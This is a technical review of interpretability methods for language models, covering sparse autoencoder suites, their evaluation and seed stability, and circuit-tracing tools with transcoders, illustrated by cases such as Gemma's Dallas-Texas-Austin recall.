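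A label like this one is only a hypothesis. Neuronpedia's launch post warned that the strongest activations can be misleading, and a later post about its labelling method acknowledges that automatic labels are often inaccurate. The newer method in that post also shows the labelling model the tokens that the feature promotes, and this might have caught the problem here. It wouldn't have caught the problem with a feature like Ronge and colleagues' "coffee" feature, whose weaker activations included "coffin".

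### Would random networks score as well?

Even an accurate label doesn't show that the model learned the feature, since the pattern could come from the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training their own SAEs on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Released suites couldn't be used for this test because they cover only trained models, but one of the random versions was Pythia's public checkpoint from step 0. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model a new random embedding for each token every time it appeared.

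Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in new text activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several researchers defended SAEs. Features that respond to a single token are the easiest to explain, and SAEs trained on random networks contain many of them. In 2023, Anthropic found many single-token features in a one-layer model with random weights, but could make little sense of the rest. One researcher quoted in the thread blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random networks to be "qualitatively much worse".

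Heap and colleagues' own data partly support this reply, since features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of trained models but not of random ones. They have also narrowed the paper's title, from a claim that SAEs can interpret randomly initialised transformers to one about the scores. The two sides now seem fairly close. High average label scores don't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned, so researchers need to look at the features themselves to find out.

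Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained their own SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One baseline froze the feature directions at their random starting values, and another froze the weights that decide when each feature activates. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let each direction move only while its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or more.

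The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones. They explained 79% of the variance in the activations, while ordinary SAEs explained 85%. Explanations of their features scored 0.87 against 0.90, and single features detected concepts such as sentiment with 0.69 accuracy against 0.72. On a test of editing one fact without disturbing others, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

But this baseline isn't fully random, because its directions have a lot of room to learn. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was originally perpendicular to it. When the directions were frozen, the SAEs explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on the editing test. They did match ordinary SAEs at detecting concepts, with both scoring 0.70 at one sparsity level. The concept test is therefore the weakest of the four, probably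 because a dictionary with tens of thousands of random directions will contain some that happen to track a concept.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check directly whether SAEs recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, despite explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features per token, recovered 43%. This is stronger evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, though only in an artificial setting where features occur independently. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

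### A score that depends on one direction

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined variance explained, the score that most SAE releases report. Language models produce a few extremely large activations, often at the first token. As a result, most of the variance can lie along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it does badly on everything else. If the direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance, then approximately

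$$\text{unexplained share elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w_1}$$

In the middle of GPT-2, $w_1$ is 0.97, so the error on the remaining variance is about 33 times the reported error. An SAE that explains 99.6% of the total variance therefore misses about 13% of the remainder. The worst case was Qwen 2.5 7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the remainder.

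Those figures come from SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on ten models. Unlike the two random-baseline studies, they also tested released dictionaries, by measuring how many times larger the error was outside the dominant direction than overall:

| Released SAEs | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |
| Pythia SAEs | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
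| Qwen-Scope | 98.8 |

Most suites come out well, largely because of how their developers prepared the activations. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionary, for example, has a ratio of 1.03 with normalisation and 10.9 in the model's original units. Qwen-Scope's ratio is high largely because of extreme activations, which the Qwen team removed before training. The team didn't publish its cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried removing activations above 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations at the layers they tested and lowered the ratio to about 1.03. The SAEs therefore work well on the ordinary activations they were trained on, but someone who applied them to every token without knowing about the filter would get very different results.

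The same dominant direction distorts rankings of which features matter most, and many of the top-ranked features don't reappear when only the seed changes. Users of existing suites can correct for this without retraining anything. Delisle and Tan suggest excluding features that point partly along this direction from the ranking, which removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the active features in their SAEs. They published their code and SAEs, so others can check whether the correction helps on different models.

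### Models without a suite

A suite works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so nobody can use Gemma Scope to test a feature in Claude. An outsider can at most look for a similar feature in Gemma.

Suites also influence which open models people study. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026) uses Gemma Scope and Llama Scope with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, both released in 2024. Researchers even use the same layer. For Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues published the full range of SAE widths only at layer 12, where the October study compares widths and Korznikov and colleagues ran their main experiments. Findings about SAEs in general may therefore rest heavily on one middle layer of one small model.

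A dictionary also has to be easy to find. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reported that its researchers knew of no public transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B. A year later, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* listed two sets and credited them to Llama Scope's 2024 paper.

Researchers can avoid depending on suites by studying a model's own neurons, which come with the weights of any open model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic argue that neurons are easier to interpret than many researchers assumed, if one looks at what they add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the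 password-cracking program John the Ripper, but an automatic description based on when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. If their results hold for other models, researchers could test many claims without choosing a dictionary.

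## Is one released dictionary enough?

Everyone who downloads a model gets the same neurons, but the features in a dictionary can change with the random seed used to train it. Suppose a researcher finds a feature for percent signs in a released dictionary and reports that the model represents percent signs separately from other punctuation. If ten dictionaries trained with different seeds had no such feature, the finding would probably reflect that one training run rather than the model, but someone who has only the released dictionary couldn't tell.

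### Matching features across seeds

Feature numbers don't carry over from one SAE to another, so researchers compare the features' directions, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, which has 768 dimensions, nearly always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Most studies treat two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, which is far above chance but still allows an angle of about 46 degrees.

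Suppose SAEs A and B have three features each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule matches each feature in A to its nearest neighbour in B. A1 is matched to B1, and A2 and A3 are both matched to B2. All three cosines are above 0.7, so 100% of A's features count as shared.

A stricter rule allows each feature in B only one partner and picks the pairing with the highest total cosine, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. Here the best pairing is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of 2.25, while swapping the last two partners gives 2.00. A3's cosine with its new partner is only 0.40, which is below the threshold, so 67% of the features are shared. A researcher could also skip the threshold and report the pairs' average cosine, 0.75. The same two dictionaries score 100%,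 67% or 0.75, depending on the method. In real dictionaries the two matching rules usually agree much better than this, but an average cosine and a percentage of shared features are still different quantities.

### How much changes with the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in random seed. They matched the features twice, once by decoder weights (the feature's direction) and once by encoder weights (which determine when it activates). A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. In SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. In SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared.

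Training more SAEs recovered some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it would activate. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Features that reappeared in more SAEs had better explanations on average, but a good explanation doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear.

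Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap between seeds, and longer training increased it. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which discourages strong activations, shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

This difference between SAE types helps explain why some earlier results looked reassuring. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small by nearest neighbour and found that ordinary SAEs learned similar features with different seeds. A variant trained only to preserve the model's final output learned features that changed a lot with the seed, probably because many sets of features can lead to the same output. A second variant, which also had to reproduce the activations of later layers, was stable across seeds.

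Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field should treat consistency between runs as an essential test of an SAE. They propose to measure it with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), the average cosine under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of the $n$ features:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

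TopK SAEs with about 16,000 features on Pythia-160M scored 0.80. This is something of a best case, since Song and colleagues tuned the settings for the highest score. But matched features with a high cosine did seem to represent the same thing. A language model rated how similar the explanations of matched features were, from 1 to 10, and gave an average of 8.3 to pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 to pairs with cosines below 0.12.

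Rare features were much less consistent. Those that activated fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones, so an average for the whole dictionary is not much help to someone who cares about one rare feature.

Song and colleagues also found that TopK was more consistent than ReLU, the opposite of Paulo and Belrose's result. Their ReLU SAEs had many features that were almost never active, and these contributed little to the average. This may not explain the whole disagreement, because the two studies also used different layers and training settings.

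### A score for each feature

A user of a released dictionary needs to know which features are reliable, not just how many. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with about 16,000 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they computed how often it reappeared in the others:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a feature at cosine} \geq 0.7}{95}$$

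They call a feature stable if this share is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 other SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in no more than four). About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable, but these figures are approximate because another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for what looks like the same setup. The average feature reappeared about 75% of the time.

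To test how much each group mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues ablated a random set of stable features, then four times as many unstable ones. They ablated more unstable features to compensate for these being active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features. Removing the unstable features barely affected the SAE's reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. This test measures average effects on general text, so a particular unstable feature might still matter for some narrow behaviour.

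Explanations of unstable features tended to describe the spelling of words, such as "the substring 'wr' at the start of words". Explanations of stable features more often described phrases or grammatical roles, such as phrases that refer back to something already mentioned. From the explanations alone, GPT-5 correctly guessed whether a feature was stable for 88 of 100 features.

Together, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they occupied much the same region for every seed, so they weren't just noise. Each SAE seems to describe this region with a different set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this could happen by building artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds almost always recovered the 80, but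 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared region can therefore cause instability, though unstable features in real models may have other causes as well.

Stability also distinguishes trained models from ones with random weights, which automatic label scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

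### A useful decomposition or a training fault?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because better methods and settings produce much more consistent dictionaries. If they are right, the inconsistency comes mostly from how the dictionaries are trained, and better training should remove it.

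More training data helps. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, 2% of the features strictly matched the large run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The usual scores, such as reconstruction, were already close to those of the large run. A developer who stops training when these scores level off could therefore publish a dictionary whose features would change with more data. Two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper have the same feature number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. Agreement between runs with different seeds could be lower.

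But more data alone doesn't solve the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

Changing the type of SAE has a larger effect. These are their results for four types on the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
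| Hierarchical TopK (must work at several sparsity levels) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE has almost no instability, but its reconstruction is somewhat worse. In this table, every gain in stable features comes with a loss in variance explained, so a developer who chooses an SAE for its reconstruction score may well be choosing a less stable one.

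Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to fix the causes directly. They allowed features to take negative values, penalised features that overlap when active together, and used an encoder that refines its answer in five steps. On one set of artificial data, the average cosine between seeds rose from 0.61 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.999 with all three changes. On Pythia-160M, the ordinary SAE scored 0.81 and negative values alone raised this to 0.87, but adding the other two changes lowered it to 0.80. The researchers suspect the remaining obstacle is that the more complex SAE is hard to optimise. The results support the idea of a training fault, but nobody in these studies has fixed it on a real language model without some drawback.

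They also proved that, with some dictionaries, two SAEs can have identical directions and equally good reconstructions but activate different features on the same input. In the ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched features had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of features active on a token overlapped by only 40% (the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either). A claim about which texts activate a feature may therefore need its own check, even if the feature's direction reappears in another SAE.

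Another approach changes the language model. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a model around a fixed dictionary until its activations are sparse sums of that dictionary's features, which can make the features unique. This could be useful for new models, but it doesn't help check a claim about an existing model, because fine-tuning produces a different one.

To get a more stable dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the roughly 16,000 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary was far more stable than an ordinary SAE and explained almost as much variance. On standard tests, it was slightly better at detecting concepts and slightly worse at targeted edits. Some features became less stable during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions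 are useful for reconstruction. The method also requires training several SAEs instead of one.

Neither reading explains everything. The trade-off with reconstruction and the well-labelled unmatched features are what one would expect if an SAE gives only one of many useful decompositions. But a feature that reappears in more than 90 of 95 runs is hardly arbitrary. It could still be wrong, because all 96 SAEs had the same design and were trained on the same activations in the same order, so they could share a bias. An SAE of another type or size might also reliably find a different set of features. Still, a feature that doesn't reappear even under these favourable conditions is a poor basis for a claim about the model.

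### Which claims depend on the seed

Feature counts are the clearest case where one dictionary isn't enough. If a dictionary has 12 features about bridges, training with another seed might give 9 or 15. The number describes how one SAE divided up the topic. A claim that the model has 12 bridge concepts would need the same result from several seeds and probably several dictionary sizes.

One dictionary is not enough to support a claim about "the" feature for a concept. Another SAE could split the concept between two features or merge it with something else, and might reconstruct the activations equally well. Finding a coffee feature in one dictionary supports the claim that the activations contain information about coffee. To call it the model's coffee feature, a researcher should at least show that it reappears in other dictionaries.

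A feature's absence is the hardest thing to establish. Some researchers hope that a full list of features would let them rule out dangerous behaviour, such as lying. But if a deception feature turns up in half of all training runs, one dictionary has a 50% chance of lacking it, and five independent dictionaries have about a 3% chance of all lacking it ($0.5^5 \approx 0.03$). If it turns up in only one run in ten, the chance that all five lack it is 59%. Song and colleagues' results suggest that rare features are the most likely to go missing, and a safety researcher may well be looking for a rare one. Even training with many seeds can't prove that the model lacks a concept, since the model could represent it in a way that no SAE of that type captures.

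Steering claims don't depend on the seed in this way. Suppose that adding a certain direction to layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B makes the model write about coffee. Anyone with the weights can add the same direction at the same strength and check the result, whether or not the direction came from an SAE. This test can't show whether the direction is the only one that works, or whether the model uses it when nobody intervenes.

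Some broader findings also hold when the dictionary changes. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied SAEs to networks that solve physics equations. Matched features from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. But the study's measure of how localised causal effects are stayed stable across networks trained with different seeds.

### What to release

A developer who publishes a dictionary should ideally publish several, trained with different seeds. Three is a minimum, but some unstable features will still look stable by chance. If a feature counts as stable when it reappears in all the other SAEs, one that reappears half the time will pass 25% of the time with three SAEs and about 6% of the time with five. Few features in Gerasimov and colleagues' study were in this middle range, so a handful of seeds would sort most of them correctly. The extra SAEs can also reuse the same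 activations, so the language model doesn't have to process the text again.

The release should also state the seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They think this probably contributed to another team's good results when matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

Publishing a stability score for each feature would add almost nothing to the download size and would let users avoid unstable features without matching dictionaries themselves. A score is hard to interpret without the matching rule, the threshold and the number of seeds behind it. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares every score with those for random dictionaries. It reports that with limited training data, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds is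 still close to chance.

For suites that have only one seed, it may be possible to estimate the stability scores. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six statistics computed from a single SAE and some activations. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded features were more stable, though Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

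A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model, after which it reached 77%. They tested it only on TopK SAEs, so it is too early to rely on it for Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU SAEs. Training the classifier also requires SAEs from several seeds, though perhaps it only has to be trained once.

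Outsiders who want to train a dictionary with another seed need the training code, the activation settings and the order of the text. The order matters because Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every seed the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes features easier to match, so published stability figures may be too high. Training one extra dictionary on reordered text would test this. If the developers keep the training text private, as Google did with Gemma Scope, an outsider has to use other text. If a feature then fails to reappear, the cause could be the seed or the text.

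## What did open circuit-tracing tools allow others to test?

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers need to know which features cause which others, even if the same features reappear in every dictionary. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for this, circuit tracing, along with results on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. In one of the best-known results, the model completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Anthropic's researchers found a "Texas" step in between, as if the model first identified the state and then its capital. The output alone can't show this step, because a model that had memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin would give the same answer.

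### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training transcoders. A per-layer transcoder imitates a single feed-forward layer. Ameisen and colleagues mainly used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one. Its reconstruction of the output of layer $\ell$ is

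$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists how active the features of layer $\ell'$ are and $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the directions they write to layer $\ell$. This shortens the explanation when a model strengthens the same concept over many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder represented them all with features in the first layer.

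The researchers then build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's reconstructions for the feed-forward layers and leaving attention unchanged. Its outputs often differ from the original model's. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

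To study one prompt, researchers add error terms, the differences between the real feed-forward outputs and the reconstructions. They also freeze the attention patterns and layer-norm divisors at their values for that prompt. The corrected model then matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

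Freezing these parts makes the effect of one feature on another linear, so the researchers can calculate it exactly:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature $s$, $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of the frozen connections from $s$ to $t$, and $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$ before its activation threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 6 from a "Dallas" feature, 1 from a "state" feature and 1 from an error term. Its input is 8, and one eighth of that is unexplained, because error terms have no incoming connections. Calculating these effects for all the active features, input tokens and likely outputs gives the attribution graph.

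Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers prune it to the parts that most influence the output. The default settings typically remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the explained behaviour by 20%. A person then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones into "supernodes", such as all the features related to Texas. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered every case they needed, so two people could draw different diagrams from the same graph.

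The last step is to change features in the real model and check whether the effects match the graph. In Haiku, the graph for "36+59=" showed one path computing the final digit and others estimating the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for the final digit 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the tens digit stayed the same and the final digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The paths seem to be real, but the graph didn't predict the exact answer.

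### What Anthropic released, and when

With the March papers, Anthropic published guidance on building cross-layer transcoders, details of the pruning method and the code for its interactive graph viewer. A companion paper used the method for nine case studies of Haiku, on behaviours such as planning and multi-step reasoning. Anthropic didn't release Haiku's weights or its transcoders, the largest of which had 30 million features. Outsiders can inspect the published Haiku graphs on Neuronpedia, but they can't trace a new prompt or repeat an intervention on Haiku.

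Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a library that does the same for open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it during an Anthropic fellowship, mentored by two of the original researchers. Users can generate, label and share graphs, and change features to see how the output responds. The library initially supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and Neuronpedia offered a version for Gemma that needs no programming. By mid-June, users had generated almost 5,000 graphs there (Lin, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, 2025).

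Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, report that the library can trace models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. A user needs only one prompt, where older tools required a dataset and a score. These are the ready-made transcoders that the paper lists:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
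| Gemma 2 2B | Yes, from Gemma Scope | Yes, in two sizes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | No |

Cross-layer transcoders are scarce because training them takes a lot of compute. Each feature needs a separate set of weights for every later layer, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, has since made it easier to train them and build graphs, and McDougall and colleagues included some in Gemma Scope 2.

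Outsiders could test the method on other models, but not Anthropic's findings about Haiku. The models they could use were much smaller, so a missing mechanism might mean only that a small model lacks the ability. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) followed up the planning result on Qwen3 models and reports that planning emerges as models grow. The transcoders often differ too. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37. This score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens instead of to error terms, so more than half of the influence in the per-layer graph was unexplained.

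### Testing the method on a known circuit

Circuit tracing is easiest to judge where researchers already know roughly what it should find. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a task that Hanna and two co-authors had analysed in GPT-2 Small in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. The earlier study found feed-forward neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

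Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and wrote its own code to build and prune the graph. It then took the 16 features that most influenced each of the ten most likely outputs and, for about 100 starting years, measured which years each feature promoted.

The graph led from the token "11" to the final position, as expected, and several important features promoted larger numbers. Goodfire found this without the laborious interventions of the original study. But the individual features looked quite different from the neurons. One of the most influential promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another affected the output only when the starting year was exactly 11. A third promoted small numbers, the wrong direction for this task. A fourth promoted even years after odd ones and was also active just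 before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

This is a partial success for the method. Someone with only the graph would have found the right part of the model and several relevant features, but probably not the simple rule that the neurons follow. Goodfire suggests that selecting features from a single prompt let in distracting features, and that combining many prompts might recover a cleaner circuit. Its analysis also measured each feature's direct effect on the output in isolation, which may not suit features that write to many layers. The study didn't change any features inside GPT-2, so it can't show whether the neurons or the transcoder features give the better account.

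### What five organisations found together

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode reviewed these efforts in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. They report that several groups had reimplemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings, although small models often had less interesting mechanisms. The review isn't an independent audit, because the people who developed the method helped write it, but it discusses the problems openly.

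Transcoders can break up structures that the model represents as a whole. Other researchers had found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show a collection of lookup-table features, each covering particular combinations of digits. Both could be valid descriptions, but researchers wouldn't discover the helix from the graph. A graph also records what happened on only one prompt, so a graph of 57 + 39 may not show how the model adds in general. In many graphs, error terms account for so much of the influence that researchers can't trace the important steps.

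The teams also compared types of transcoder on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Cross-layer transcoders generally had the best replacement scores for a given number of active features, though per-layer ones weren't dramatically worse. But the score doesn't always match other measures of quality. When the researchers fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders to make the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, the KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

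*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that transcoders reconstructed individual layers about as well as alternatives built from the model's own neurons. But when transcoders replaced all the layers at once, the predictions diverged from the original model's substantially more than with any of the neuron-based versions.

### Do the graphs show the model's own steps?

Ameisen and colleagues tested this on their own models. They compared how strongly one feature influenced another in the graph with what happened to the second feature when they ablated the first in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a decent guide to which connections matter. They also made the same changes in the real model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.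 Claims about long chains of steps therefore need more checking than claims about two neighbouring steps.

Researchers have since found a reason why cross-layer transcoders in particular might miss steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a test on a tiny two-layer network that the researchers built by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. Its inputs are four true-or-false values. The first layer checks whether $a$ and $b$ differ and whether $c$ and $d$ differ, and the second checks whether both answers are yes. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can write only to their own layer's output, found both steps.

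The training penalty favors one early feature that writes to every layer over a sequence of features that reflects what the model does. This is because the penalty depends on the combined length of all the directions that a feature writes. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a total length of 4.

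The pattern also appears in real models. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers ran the same prompts through Hanna and Piotrowski's cross-layer transcoder and Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all the direct contributions to the top output came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs they were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

The cross-layer and per-layer graphs gave different explanations for one prompt, in which Gemma recites the MIT software licence and produces the word "sell" in a list of verbs. The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation, while the per-layer graph showed a general feature for present-tense verbs working together with features for words about selling. The verb feature seems to be real, because it was active in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of such verbs and in none of 20 controls, and suppressing it changed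 "sell" to "selling". The researchers couldn't find a counterpart to it in the cross-layer transcoder.

They acknowledge that nobody knows Gemma's true circuit for this text, so the per-layer graph could be the misleading one. A commenter on the forum post presenting the work also objected that one missing feature could just be a gap in one transcoder. That objection applies less to the layer-by-layer results, but those are indirect. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic had also described toy problems in which transcoders match a network's outputs by a different mechanism, so the risk isn't limited to one design.

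### Dallas, Texas and Austin in open models

Two-step recall is the kind of circuit that a cross-layer transcoder might flatten, which makes the Dallas result a good one to follow. Hanna and colleagues traced it in Gemma 2 2B and found Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". They then traced the same sentence with "Oakland" and found California features. Finally, they went back to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their usual value, in layers 16 to 21:

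| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 0.303 |

In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) got similar results on Neuronpedia. Suppressing the "capital" features made Gemma answer "Texas", and suppressing the Texas features made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof.

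There is good evidence that Gemma has a separate representation of the state and uses it to choose the capital. If the Texas features merely happened to be active alongside a memorised answer, swapping them for California features shouldn't produce Sacramento. But these are large interventions on one sentence, and Hanna and colleagues don't compare them with equally large changes to random features. Lindsey and colleagues found that Gemma's graph also has shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin, which may partly explain why "Austin" kept some of its probability after the swap.

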